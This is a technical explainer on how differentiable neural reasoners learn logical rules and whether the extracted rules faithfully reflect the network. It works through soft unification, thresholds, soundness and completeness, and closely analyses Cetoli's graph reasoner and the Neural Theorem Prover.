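# Reading the learned rules of differentiable neural reasoners as logical statements

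## Rules, embeddings and what a correct translation requires

Differentiable neural reasoners are machine-learning systems that draw logical inferences by arithmetic on vectors. They take a set of facts, such as who is whose parent, and predict facts missing from the set. Researchers mostly test them on knowledge graphs, which are large, nearly always incomplete databases of facts about named things. Rocktäschel (2017), in *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, cites a count showing that 71% of the people in Freebase, a collaborative database, had no recorded place of birth.

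Programs have reasoned with explicit if-then rules for decades. People can read and correct such rules, but doing the same with the numbers inside a trained network is very hard. Several groups have therefore built networks that imitate rule-based reasoning, with a final step that translates the learned numbers into rules. In *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) identify safety-critical uses and legal demands for explanation as the settings where the rules most need to match the network. Checking that they match requires terms from both logic and machine learning.

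### Facts, rules and inference

A *predicate* is a named property or relation, such as parentOf. A *fact* applies a predicate to particular things, which logicians call constants. Rocktäschel explains the logic with the family from *The Simpsons*, and a cut-down version of that example needs only two facts:

```
parentOf(abe, homer)
parentOf(homer, lisa)
```

A *rule* contains variables, written here as x, y and z, which can stand for any constant:

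```
grandparentOf(x, y) ← parentOf(x, z) ∧ parentOf(z, y)
```

The *head*, to the left of the arrow, is the conclusion, and the *body*, to the right, is a list of conditions joined by ∧ ("and"). The rule means that if x is a parent of z and z is a parent of y, then x is a grandparent of y. Datalog is a simple logical language made of rules like this one.

*Forward inference* starts from the facts. The program looks for constants to replace the variables so that every condition in the body becomes a known fact. Here x = abe, z = homer and y = lisa work, so the program adds grandparentOf(abe, lisa) to the facts. A Datalog engine repeats this step until it can derive no new facts.

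*Backward inference* starts from a question. Suppose someone asks for Abe's grandchildren, written grandparentOf(abe, Q) with Q unknown. The program finds a rule whose head fits the question, sets x to abe and y to Q, and then has two smaller questions to answer, parentOf(abe, z) and parentOf(z, Q). The fact about Abe and Homer gives z = homer, which leaves parentOf(homer, Q). The fact about Homer and Lisa then gives Q = lisa. The programming language Prolog works this way.

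Both directions depend on *unification*, which makes two expressions match by filling in their variables. A variable can match anything, but two names match only if they are identical. If the database contains grandfatherOf(abe, lisa) and the question uses grandpaOf, an ordinary prover finds no answer unless someone has written a rule connecting the two names.

### Matching by similarity

An *embedding* is a learned vector, or list of numbers, that stands for a word, a thing or a predicate. Training tends to give similar vectors to predicates that hold of the same things, so grandpaOf and grandfatherOf end up close together. One measure of closeness is the *dot product*, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Another is *cosine similarity*, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors so that only their directions count. It is 1 for vectors that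 point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

If the vector for grandpaOf is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for grandfatherOf is (0.8, 0.6), their dot product is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is also 0.96. Rocktäschel's prover instead uses e raised to minus the distance between the vectors, which gives about 0.75 for the same pair. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

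*Soft unification* replaces the test for identical names with such a score. The question about grandpaOf can now match the fact about grandfatherOf, with a slightly lower score than an exact match. A rule with several conditions also needs a soft version of "and". Rocktäschel takes the minimum of the match scores, so a proof's score is that of its worst match. *ANDRE* (2026), a more recent rule learner, uses a smoothed minimum instead.

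Replacing exact matching with a similarity score also allows the network to learn by gradient descent. In gradient descent, the training program computes how the error would change if each number in the network changed slightly, then moves every number a small step in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't work with exact matching, because two names are either the same or different and no small step leads from one to the other. A similarity score changes gradually as the numbers change, so the program can compute which direction to move them.

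To learn a rule, the designer supplies a *rule template*, a rule shape with blanks for predicates:

```
#1(x, y) ← #2(x, z) ∧ #3(z, y)
```

Each blank starts as a random vector. During training, the network has to prove a known fact, say grandparentOf(abe, lisa), from the other facts. The proof scores well only if #1 lies near grandparentOf and both #2 and #3 lie near parentOf.

The algebra is simplest when a dot product scores the match. Let v be the vector in the blank #2, let u be the vector of parentOf, and let the score be σ(v·u), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The slope of the score with respect to v is σ(v·u)(1 − σ(v·u)) u, a positive multiple of u, so an update that raises the score moves v slightly towards parentOf. Rocktäschel also trains on made-up facts with a target score of 0, which push the vectors away from matches that would prove those facts. After enough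 updates, the template becomes the grandparent rule or something close to it.

The blanks still hold vectors at this point. To make the rule readable, *decoding* replaces each learned vector with the name of a known predicate, usually the nearest one. This can hide part of what the rule does. Suppose training leaves #2 with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to parentOf and 0.90 to guardianOf. The printed rule contains only parentOf, but the network will apply it to facts about guardians almost as strongly, and a reader can't tell that from the printed rule.

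### Three thresholds

Scores vary continuously, but a rule is either printed or not, and a fact is either asserted or not. The system therefore has to apply a threshold, and it can do so at three points.

| Threshold | Score that it cuts | Effect above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Similarity between one condition of a rule and one fact | The fact counts as satisfying the condition |
| Prediction | The model's overall score for a possible new fact | The model asserts the fact |
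| Extraction | The confidence score of a candidate rule | The program prints the rule |

Not every system has all three. A match threshold is part of how a rule runs, and Cetoli (2021), in *Semantic Reasoning with Differentiable Graph Transformations*, trains it and prints it inside the rule, as in person>0.6(a). The extraction threshold does not affect the network, only how much of its content is written out as rules. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022) describes a method that tries extraction thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 to collect candidates for a later filter.

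Papers often use the term "the threshold" without specifying whether it is for predicting facts or extracting rules. If the two thresholds differ, an extracted rule can derive facts that the network does not predict. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) presents a small network with one possible rule, R1(x, y) ← R2(x, y), which has a confidence of 0.5. The prediction threshold is also 0.5, and the network predicts a fact only if its score is strictly higher. Given the fact R2(a, a), the network computes a score of exactly 0.5 for R1(a, a) and so does not predict it. But with an extraction threshold of 0.4, the program prints the rule, and applying that rule to R2(a, a) derives R1(a, a).

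### Sound, complete and faithful

Before that work, as Tena Cucala and colleagues complain, papers tended to assert that the extracted rules "approximate" or "explain" the model, and judged the rules by looking them over. Their replacement is a pair of exact conditions. Let D be a dataset, meaning a finite set of facts. Write T_R(D) for the facts that one round of applying the rules R to D derives, and T_M(D) for the facts that the model M predicts from D. Then:

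- R is *sound* for M if T_R(D) ⊆ T_M(D) for every dataset D. The rules derive nothing that the model does not also predict.
- R is *complete* for M if T_M(D) ⊆ T_R(D) for every dataset D. The rules derive everything that the model predicts.
- R is *faithful* to M if it is both, in which case rules and model give the same output on every dataset.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. An empty set of rules is sound for any model because it derives nothing, and a set that derives every possible fact is complete for any model. In practice, completeness is often harder to achieve, and extracted rules can miss most of a network's predictions.

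Wang and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a model that suggests diagnoses. The dataset has five facts: fever is indicative of flu, fever is indicative of tuberculosis, Alice has a fever, Alice has been in contact with Bob, and Bob has a diagnosis of flu. From these the model predicts diagnose(alice, flu). Now suppose that the extraction program prints this rule:

```
diagnose(x, y) ← hasSymptom(x, z) ∧ indicativeOf(z, y)
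```

The rule is unsound because it derives diagnose(alice, tuberculosis), which the model does not predict. It also derives Alice's flu, so a doctor who checked it only against that diagnosis would not notice the error. The rule that Wang and colleagues give as the proper explanation keeps both conditions and adds two more: x must have been in contact with another person, and that person must already have the diagnosis y.

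Alice gets the diagnosis because she has a symptom of flu and has met someone with flu. Bob does not have tuberculosis, so the rule derives nothing about tuberculosis. If the printout omitted this rule and no other printed rule covered the case, the printed rules would be incomplete and would not explain the model's prediction.

These definitions must hold for every dataset. Rules and a network can agree on a test set, however large, and still disagree on the next patient. One bad dataset refutes soundness, but testing alone cannot establish it because there are infinitely many datasets. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to establish soundness for those parts of a network in which extra facts can never lower a score. To check the grandparent rule, one builds a dataset from its body alone, parentOf(a,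 b) and parentOf(b, c), and looks at whether the network predicts grandparentOf(a, c). One then repeats this for each way in which the variables could share a constant. If the network passes these few cases, it passes all of them, because any other dataset that satisfies the body only adds facts. Morris and colleagues also prove, for the graph networks they study, that applying a sound rule several times derives nothing beyond what the model would predict if applied the same number of times.

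Other authors use the same words for different things. In *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics*, the "soundness filter" is a cut-off on a rule's precision, which is the share of cases satisfying the rule's body in which the data also contain its head. If the grandparent rule fires for three pairs of people and the database lists two of them as grandparent and grandchild, its precision is 2/3, though the third pair may just be missing from the records. Precision measures how well the rule matches the data, not whether the network obeys it. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) notes the same problem with "fidelity" and "completeness", which in the literature often refer to agreement with the training data instead of the network.

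### Readable, true to the model, true of the world

*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) distinguishes fidelity, how well rules mimic a network, from accuracy, how well they generalise. Neither measures whether a person can read the rules. Fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the network is wrong, because a rule that reproduces the network's mistake gains fidelity but loses accuracy. Zhou advises first deciding whether the goal is to find good rules about the subject or to explain the network, then dropping fidelity in the first case and accuracy in the second.

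A network may not follow a rule even when the rule is readable and true of the data. Morris and colleagues trained a popular kind of graph neural network, which passes numbers along the links between things, on data to which other researchers had added the consequences of known rules. With ordinary training, no Datalog rule was sound for these networks, not even the rules used to generate the data, although near-perfect accuracy on such data would suggest that a network had learned them. Adding a fact can lower a score in these networks as well as raise it, so for any rule there is some dataset on which the body holds but the network fails to predict the head.

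The opposite case is a false rule that the network follows without exception. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, extracted provably sound rules from networks trained on a dataset about university life. The networks classified 91.5% of the test cases correctly. Under one rule, which had no conditions, everything is a publication. Under another, every graduate student is a research assistant. The extraction was correct, because the network had learned these absurd rules.

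Errors of this kind can be much less conspicuous. For one restricted type of model, Wang and colleagues prove that their printed rules are faithful, and among the ten highest-scoring rules from a family dataset is this one:

```
sister(x, y) ← daughter(x, z) ∧ mother(z, y)
```

The rule doesn't require x and y to be different people, so it implies that every daughter is her own sister. It reads well, and most people would accept it without noticing the error.

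A rule can also be easy to read but false. Rocktäschel's prover learned that a country lies in a region if a neighbouring country does. Rocktäschel remarks that this will not always hold. Egypt and Israel, for example, share a border but lie on different continents. Other rules are true to the model but nearly useless to a reader. When Morris and Horrocks built a sound rule to explain each correct prediction on the university data, the rules had 25 conditions on average. Looking for a short sound rule first, and using the long kind only where no short one existed, reduced the average to 11.

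Occasionally both kinds of truth can be proved. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes a network that learned which points of a graph one can reach within six steps. The paper extracts a formula from the network and proves that the formula and the intended relation each contain the other. With exact arithmetic, the network therefore computes that relation on every finite graph of the kind the paper considers. The proof was possible because "reachable within six steps" has an exact definition. Diagnoses and places of birth have no such definition, so the truth of a rule about them can only be checked against existing records.

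## A graph reasoner with trainable match thresholds

Cetoli gives every condition of a rule its own trainable match threshold. The system is a proof of concept with two toy experiments, so a reader can check its equations and learned rules by hand.

### Rules that rewrite a graph

The reasoner stores a sentence as a graph. "Joe wins the election in the USA" becomes:

```
joe(a), win(a,b), election(b), in(b,c), USA(c)
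```

The letters label nodes. A one-place predicate such as joe(a) names a node, and a two-place predicate such as win(a,b) links two nodes. *Pynsett* (Cetoli, 2020) describes an earlier program that took rules a person had written in plain English and matched them against graphs of this kind. The newer system accepts hand-written rules and can also learn new ones.

Each rule has two parts. The MATCH part lists the conditions:

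```
MATCH person(a), win(a,b), election(b)
```

The program looks for a piece of the graph with this shape, in which every node and link is similar enough to the corresponding condition. Here joe matches person, and the other two conditions match exactly. The CREATE part then describes the new graph:

```
CREATE (a), be(a,b), president(b)
```

In CREATE, the unnamed (a) keeps the matched node under its original name, so Joe remains joe. A node with a name, like president(b), is new, so b stands for the election in MATCH and for the president in CREATE. In Datalog a variable keeps one value throughout a rule, so reading this rule as Datalog would imply that the election is a president.

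The new graph replaces the old one. Cetoli borrows this from STRIPS, a planning language from 1971 in which each action has preconditions and effects. Datalog, by contrast, only adds facts. Cetoli also allows each rule only once per chain, to avoid a known planning problem in which reaching one goal undoes another. This prevents recursion, such as applying one ancestor rule repeatedly to trace ancestors through a family tree.

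### What person>0.6(a) means

The node vectors come from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors computed from how often words occur near each other. Each vector has 300 entries. The code repository, *fractalego/dgt*, uses a version of GloVe that covers 2,196,017 words and symbols. The relations get random vectors.

With thresholds added, the conditions of the election rule become person>0.6(a), win>0.7(a,b) and election>0.6(b). Each number is a minimum cosine similarity, which Cetoli calls the normalised dot product. Since the cosine of 53° is about 0.6, person>0.6(a) covers all vectors within 53° of a centre. The word "person" names the centre, or the known word closest to it if training has left the centre slightly away from that word's vector. A threshold of 0.7 narrows the region to within 46° of the centre, and 0.9 narrows it to within 26°.

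A cosine threshold of 0.6 accepts vectors within 53° of the target, which covers almost a third of all directions in two dimensions but hardly any in 300. The cosine between two random 300-dimensional vectors is usually within about 0.06 of zero, so 0.6 is about ten standard deviations away. A node condition can still match several words, because GloVe places related words close together. But if the relation vectors are random and have about as many dimensions, a condition that has learned the vector for "spouse" will match almost no other relation, not even "husband". Approximate matching would then be almost entirely limited to node names.

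### From a template to a loss

Cetoli's templates mark each blank with an asterisk:

```
MATCH *(a), *(a,b), *(b)
CREATE (b), *(b,d), *(d)
```

The designer supplies templates, a set of facts and a goal, which is the graph the rules should produce. The program lists every possible path from the facts to the goal and trains each path separately. It keeps the vectors of the facts and the goal fixed and adjusts the vectors, thresholds and weights of the rules.

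One matrix records how well the facts match the conditions:

```
S = M ⊙ Softmax(PᵀF − T)
```

The columns of P are the condition vectors and the columns of F are the fact vectors, so PᵀF holds the dot product of every condition with every fact. T holds the thresholds. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the sum of the results. M is a mask with a 1 for each matching pair and a 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

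Take a cut-down version of the election rule with two conditions and two facts, leave out the thresholds for now, and suppose that the cosines are as follows:

| Condition | joe | election |
|---|---|---|
| person | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| election | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If softmax normalizes each row, the person row becomes 0.62 and 0.38, and the election row becomes 0.29 and 0.71. The mask keeps person–joe (0.62) and election–election (0.71). Even an exact match gets only 0.71, because softmax gives part of the total to every other fact. If the USA node were also present, with a cosine of 0.2 to person, Joe's share would fall from 0.62 to 0.45. An irrelevant fact can therefore lower the score of a match. The soundness test of Morris and colleagues depends on extra facts never lowering a score, so it would not work on this one.

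A second matrix, R, passes the scores from the conditions to the created nodes. For two conditions and two created nodes it is

```
R = w [1 1]
      [1 1]
```

where w is a trainable weight for the whole rule. Both created nodes receive w(0.62 + 0.71), or 1.33w. This is a sum, and a sum is a poor version of "and": if the score for Joe were 0, the created nodes would still receive 0.71w. Rocktäschel's minimum avoids this problem. Here the matching of shapes has to ensure that every condition holds, because the arithmetic does not.

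A chain of rules becomes a product of these matrices, applied from right to left:

```
fₙ = Sₙ₋₁ … R₁ S₁ R₀ S₀ f₀
```

The vector f₀ contains a 1 for each starting fact, and fₙ contains the final scores. The product ends with an S that has no R after it. Cetoli doesn't explain this last matrix, but it presumably compares the final graph with the goal. Without such a comparison, the vector that training should turn into "president" would not appear in the product and so could not be trained. Relations go through a parallel product.

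The last step is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

```
L = g log(fₙ) + gʳ log(fₙʳ)
```

Here g has a 1 for each node of the goal and a 0 in each unused position, and the terms with r are the equivalent for relations. Cetoli calls this binary cross-entropy, but the formula lacks two parts of it. The first is a minus sign, which Boué (2025) includes in the cross-entropy formula in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, a step-by-step derivation of how transformer networks learn. Without it, the formula would reward scores close to 0, so the omission is probably a misprint. The second is the term (1 − g) log(1 − fₙ), which penalises high scores where the target is 0.

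Without that term, a larger w always reduces the loss, and the equations don't keep the scores below 1. This doesn't harm the vectors, because log(wx) = log w + log x, so their gradient doesn't depend on w. But a large w can raise the final score, so a good score is weak evidence that the conditions match well.

### The two experiments

In one experiment Cetoli wanted the system to learn that a person married to a first lady is president. The facts were:

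```
person(a), spouse(a,b), person(b), be(a,c), first-lady(c)
```

The goal was person(a), profession(a,b), president(b), and the template had the same shape as the facts:

```
MATCH *(a), *(a,b), *(b), *(a,c), *(c)
CREATE (b), *(b,d), *(d)
```

Leaving out the thresholds, the system learned this rule:

```
MATCH person(a), first-lady(b), person(c), be(a,b), spouse(a,c)
CREATE (b), president(d), profession(b,d)
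```

Cetoli calls the task trivial but fundamental, and admits that success is almost guaranteed when the template fits the facts and the goal so closely. The experiment shows that gradient descent can move random vectors to the right words.

The other experiment required two rules. Its facts describe a fruit that is round and delicious, and its goal is a fruit that is an apple. One template has to pick out the two properties and join them with a relation called "and", which Cetoli fixed in advance. The other has to start from the joined pair and produce the goal. The system learned a joining rule,

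```
MATCH fruit(a), round(b), delicious(c), be(a,b), be(a,c)
CREATE (b), (c), and(b,c)
```

and an apple rule:

```
MATCH round(a), delicious(b), and(a,b)
CREATE fruit(c), apple(d), be(c,d)
```

This is a harder test, as Cetoli points out. The conditions of the apple rule started as random vectors, and the only information about their correct values came through the joining rule. The printed thresholds, with those for relations rounded, were:

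| Rule | Nodes | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| First lady | person 0.6, first-lady 0.6, person 0.6 | be 0.636, spouse 0.634 |
| Joining | fruit 0.6, round 0.6, delicious 0.6 | be 0.6953, be 0.6958 |
| Apple | round 0.6, delicious 0.6 | and 0.9 |

Each experiment trained on one set of facts paired with one goal, and neither applied the learned rules to new facts. Cetoli leaves open whether the system can generalise from many such pairs. The obstacle is speed, because the program generates every possible path. In the first-lady template, b and c can be any two nodes linked from a. The toy facts allow two ways to place them, but a node with 100 outgoing links would allow 9,900, each needing its own training run, and every further rule in the chain multiplies the number. Cetoli suggests a guided search, or a random search that converges on the right path.

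One example also can't show whether a rule is true of the world, and neither experiment included a fact that could have contradicted the learned rules. Oranges are round and delicious too, and in the United States the wives of state governors are often called first ladies.

### What subtracting a threshold does

The election example shows that the matrix T doesn't enforce the thresholds, although Cetoli writes that it does because a negative input to softmax produces an exponentially small output. With no threshold, the scores 0.7 and 0.2 give shares of 0.62 and 0.38. Subtracting a threshold of 0.6 turns the scores into 0.1 and −0.4, but the shares stay the same. The subtraction multiplies every term by e^−0.6, which cancels when softmax divides by the total.

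Softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so one fact's share can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times another's. With two facts, the worse match gets at least 12% of the total, however high the threshold.

*AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how language models choose tools, proves that two lists give the same softmax output if and only if they differ by a constant. A threshold can therefore affect the output only if it varies within the list that softmax normalises. Whether it varies depends on the axis along which softmax is applied.

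Along a row, one condition is compared with all the facts, so the same threshold applies to every entry and cancels exactly. Down a column, one fact's total is divided among several conditions, whose thresholds can differ. In the joe column, person scores 0.7 and election scores 0.1. With both thresholds at 0.6, person gets a share of 0.65. Raising person's threshold to 0.9 lowers its share to 0.57 and gives the difference to election. The threshold therefore changes the shares but doesn't act as a cutoff, since person still gets more than half of the total even though its score of 0.7 is well below 0.9.

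Cetoli doesn't specify the direction. He compares the formula to self-attention, in which a transformer weighs the words of a text against each other. Boué explains that the weights in each row of self-attention add up to 1. The order of the matrix product is also consistent with rows for conditions and columns for facts. But Cetoli's description of M puts a match between the first condition and the second fact at position (1, 0), which would normally mean the second row and first column, counting from zero.

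The direction hardly matters for the learned rules. All the node thresholds are 0.6, and equal thresholds cancel along both rows and columns, ignoring any unused positions in the matrices. The thresholds for "be" and "spouse" differ by 0.0025, which would change the ratio between two shares by about 0.25%.

This leaves the mask. If M contains a 1 only where the similarity exceeds the threshold, the threshold works as the notation suggests. With a threshold of 0.6, Joe's 0.7 passes and the election's 0.2 does not, so the person row of S becomes 0.62 and 0. With a threshold of 0.75, both entries are 0 and the rule doesn't apply. This reading agrees with Cetoli's description of how a rule runs, and it makes the threshold printed in the rule accurate.

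However, the mask cannot work this way during training. The random vectors in a template start with cosines close to 0 to every fact, so a cut at 0.6 would set the whole mask to 0 and nothing could be learned. In training, M presumably records which condition goes with which fact on the path that the program is trying out. Even if the mask did use the thresholds, gradient descent could not train them through it, because the mask's entries jump from 1 to 0 when a threshold passes a similarity and stay constant everywhere else.

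### Why the node thresholds are all 0.6

Cetoli clips the thresholds during training so that they cannot fall below 0.6. All eight node thresholds in the learned rules are exactly 0.6, so they reflect Cetoli's limit rather than anything the system learned about people or fruit.

Nothing in training seems likely to have raised the thresholds. Suppose the code uses a formula in which the threshold does affect the score, such as σ(v·u − t), where v is the condition's vector, u is the fact's vector and t is the threshold. The slope of this score with respect to t is −σ(1 − σ), which is always negative. Every example that should match therefore pushes t down until the clipping stops it. Only an example that should not match could push t up. If joe had a cosine of 0.72 to the centre and dog had 0.64, a training example in which a dog must not become president would push the threshold towards a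 value between the two.

Cetoli's training has no examples like Rocktäschel's made-up facts, which have a target of 0. It uses one pair of facts and goal, and everything in the goal is supposed to come out true. The zeros in g mark unused positions, not false statements, so restoring the missing half of the cross-entropy would not help.

Training constrains the vectors better than the thresholds. When softmax is applied along the rows, a condition can gain a larger share for its own fact only by moving away from the other facts in the same graph. This contrast affects the centre of the region but not its width.

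The four learned relation thresholds, between 0.634 and 0.696, are harder to explain. The two within each rule are almost equal, as if they had started at the same value and were still falling when training stopped. Cetoli doesn't report the starting values. If softmax works along the rows, the thresholds get no gradient under the printed equation and should have stayed where they began. If it works down the columns, raising all of a rule's thresholds by the same amount changes nothing, so their gradients sum to zero and an update that lowers one must raise another. Training would then be unlikely to leave every node threshold at the floor. Either the node thresholds never moved, or the code computes something other than the printed equation.

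### A match is not an identity

Cetoli also translates each match into description logic, a family of languages for stating what belongs to which class and how things are related. When joe matches person, Cetoli equates this with the assertion joe ≈ person. In description logic, ≈ means that two names refer to the same individual, and class membership has a different notation. For example, *A Novel Approach to Multimedia Ontology Engineering for Automated Reasoning* (2016) uses computerAnimation(Zambezia) to place a film in a class and 房仕龍 ≈ JackieChan to state that a Chinese name and an English one refer to the same man.

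The difference matters because identity is transitive. If joe ≈ person and mary ≈ person, then joe ≈ mary, and whatever is true of Joe is true of Mary. Similarity above a threshold isn't transitive. Let the centre be (1, 0), and let two words have the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Each has a cosine of 0.6 to the centre, right at the threshold, but because they lie on opposite sides of the centre, their cosine to each other is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, well below it.

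No pair can do worse than this. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives the lowest similarity that two vectors can have, given the similarity of each to a third:

```
sim(x,y) ≥ sim(x,z)·sim(z,y) − √((1 − sim(x,z)²)(1 − sim(z,y)²))
```

Setting both known similarities to 0.6 gives −0.28 again. A higher threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since two vectors on opposite sides of a centre are always twice as far from each other as from the centre. The threshold would have to be about 0.89 to guarantee that any two matches for person have a similarity of at least 0.6.

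Logic programming calls such relations proximity relations. *Fixpoint & Proof-theoretic Semantics for CLP with Qualification and Proximity* (2010) reserves "similarity" for graded relations that are transitive and uses "proximity" for the wider class in which transitivity may fail. It works with proximity because transitivity can be counterintuitive. If a chain of matches is only as strong as its weakest match, transitivity would require any two words that match "person" at 0.6 to match each other at 0.6 or more.

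The mistake is in the translation, not the program, which carries Joe forward as joe and never replaces one matched name with the other. A logician who took the assertion literally would derive facts that the program does not, so the translated rules would be unsound. The fix is to treat person>0.6 as the name of a class, whose members are the things with vectors inside the region, and to write person>0.6(joe). Joe and Mary can then both be members without being the same person. Membership still depends on how the words occur in GloVe's source texts, so it is only a rough guide to who is a person.

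### Who becomes president

The names in the first-lady rule are all plausible, and Cetoli describes the rule as correct, but the letters seem questionable. Cetoli doesn't comment on them, so what follows is an inference from the printed text.

| Letter | In the facts | In the printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | the person who is first lady | the person who is first lady |
| b | her spouse | the first-lady node |
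| c | the first-lady node | her spouse |

The CREATE part carries b forward and gives it the profession president. In the printed rule, b is the node called first-lady, so the rule makes the first lady president. Her spouse, c, does not appear in the result.

Perhaps the letters b and c were swapped between the program and the paper. With b as the spouse, as in the facts, the template produces the intended rule. The printed version also lists all nodes before all relations, unlike the template, so it was rearranged at some point. The goal also supports this explanation, because it contains a node called person with the profession president, whereas the printed rule would produce a node called first-lady.

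Alternatively, the system may really have learned the wrong rule. Both relations in the template are blank, so b can just as well be the first-lady node, and the program tries every possible path. The loss would not necessarily prevent this, since a softmax score never falls to zero for a poor match and a larger w can make up for a low score. The fruit rules also count slightly against a printing error, because round is b and delicious is c in the joining rule, and the two appear in the right order in the apple rule.

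A mix-up of letters seems more likely, because carrying the spouse forward fits the goal exactly and should give the lower loss. The repository's training file politics.json appears, from its name, to be the first-lady example. Running it would show which node the learned rule carries forward.

Even the direction of the intended rule comes from the template. The facts use the word "person" for both the first lady and her spouse, so the two have the same vector, and the goal requires only that some person be president. If the template had carried *a* forward instead of *b*, the system could have satisfied the goal equally well by making the first lady president.

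The fruit rules also fail to preserve individuals, but in a different way. The joining rule keeps the two properties and drops the fruit that had them. The apple rule then introduces a new fruit, c, that isn't in its conditions. Datalog doesn't allow this, because every variable in the head of a rule must also appear in the body. In ordinary logic, the apple rule means that if something round is joined to something delicious, there exists a fruit that is an apple. The chain matches the goal but doesn't establish that the original fruit is an apple.

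## The Neural Theorem Prover and its nearest-name decoding

Cetoli's thresholds are meant to keep a rule from applying to facts that fit it badly. Rocktäschel and Riedel's Neural Theorem Prover (NTP), described in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017) and in the Rocktäschel thesis cited above, has no such cutoff. It accepts every match, however poor, and bases its answer on the best-scoring proof.

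### How the prover builds a proof

The NTP works backwards from a question, as Prolog does. For each partial proof, it stores the values its variables have taken and a score between 0 and 1. It extends the proof using three procedures that call one another.

*Unify* compares the goal with a fact or with the head of a rule, position by position. If one side is a variable, it takes the value on the other side and the proof's score doesn't change. If both sides are names, the match score is e raised to minus the distance between their vectors. That is 1 for identical names, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. The proof's score is the lowest match score so far.

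*Or* searches for proofs of the goal by unifying it with every fact and with the head of every rule. A match with a fact completes the proof, and a match with a rule leaves the rule's conditions to prove.

The *and* module goes through those conditions in order. For each one, it fills in the variables that already have values, passes the condition to *or* as a new goal, and carries every result to the next condition.

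A proof therefore scores as much as its worst match, and the goal scores as much as its best proof:

```
score(goal) = max over proofs ( min over matches exp(−‖θₐ − θᵦ‖) )
```

Here θₐ and θᵦ are the vectors of the two names being matched. Multiplying the match scores would also work as a soft "and", but Rocktäschel expected products to make training unstable for long proofs.

Suppose the database contains fatherOf(abe, homer) and parentOf(homer, bart), plus one rule:

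```
grandfatherOf(x, y) ← fatherOf(x, z) ∧ parentOf(z, y)
```

Someone asks whether grandpaOf(abe, bart) holds. The prover finds six proofs. The table lists every match that scores less than 1, using made-up similarities.

| Proof | Imperfect matches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal matched with fatherOf(abe, homer) | grandpaOf–fatherOf 0.3, bart–homer 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Goal matched with parentOf(homer, bart) | grandpaOf–parentOf 0.25, abe–homer 0.4 | 0.25 |
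| Rule, using the father fact and then the parent fact | grandpaOf–grandfatherOf 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rule, using the father fact twice | grandpaOf–grandfatherOf 0.9, parentOf–fatherOf 0.6, homer–abe 0.4, bart–homer 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rule, using the parent fact twice | grandpaOf–grandfatherOf 0.9, fatherOf–parentOf 0.6, abe–homer 0.4, bart–homer 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rule, using the parent fact and then the father fact | grandpaOf–grandfatherOf 0.9, fatherOf–parentOf 0.6, abe–homer 0.4, bart–abe 0.3, bart–homer 0.5 | 0.3 |

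The goal gets a score of 0.9, from the proof that a person would also choose.

### Every proof gets some score

Five of these six proofs are nonsense. The first treats being Bart's grandfather as a version of being Homer's father. The prover can't discard it, because it scores a match as e raised to minus a distance, which is never zero. A proof fails only if the two expressions being matched have different numbers of arguments, if it would use the same rule twice, or if it exceeds a depth limit. Rocktäschel and Riedel set that limit to 2, which by their definitions allows one rule per proof.

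People's names have vectors too, so a proof can also swap one person for another. The survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of proving child(bob, an) from the fact mother(an, bob). One possible derivation matches the two directly, pairing child with mother, Bob with An and An with Bob.

Keeping every proof takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 facts, a rule with two conditions produces a million proofs of a single goal, since each condition can match any fact. Rocktäschel and Riedel reduce the number of proofs by keeping only the best few matches for the first condition before trying the second.

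The NTP has no prediction threshold either. It scores every possible fact, and the experiments only check whether true facts score higher than false ones. Soundness and completeness, as defined earlier, concern the set of facts a model asserts, so one has to choose a threshold before applying either term to the NTP.

### Training and templates

The training program hides each known fact before the prover tries to derive it, since otherwise the prover would match the fact to itself and give it a perfect score. The program makes up false facts by replacing the first name, the second name or both in a known fact. Each training step uses 10 known facts and 40 made-up ones.

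For three of their four datasets, Rocktäschel and Riedel used 20 copies each of three rule templates:

```
#1(x, y) ← #2(x, y)
#1(x, y) ← #2(y, x)
#1(x, y) ← #2(x, z) ∧ #3(z, y)
```

All vectors start at random, and only the best proof of each fact affects the update, so learning is slow at first. A second version, NTPλ, therefore trains alongside ComplEx, a model that scores each fact directly from its vectors without rules. The two share vectors during training, but only the prover makes the final predictions.

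### Decoding and the confidence bound

The formula for decoding a learned vector θᵢ, with p ranging over the known predicates, is:

```
decode(θᵢ) = the p with the largest exp(−‖θᵢ − θₚ‖)
```

The program also prints a confidence γ, which is the similarity between vector and name at the blank where the fit is worst:

```
γ = minᵢ maxₚ exp(−‖θᵢ − θₚ‖)
```

If the three vectors of a rule have similarities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90 to their nearest names, the rule's confidence is 0.80.

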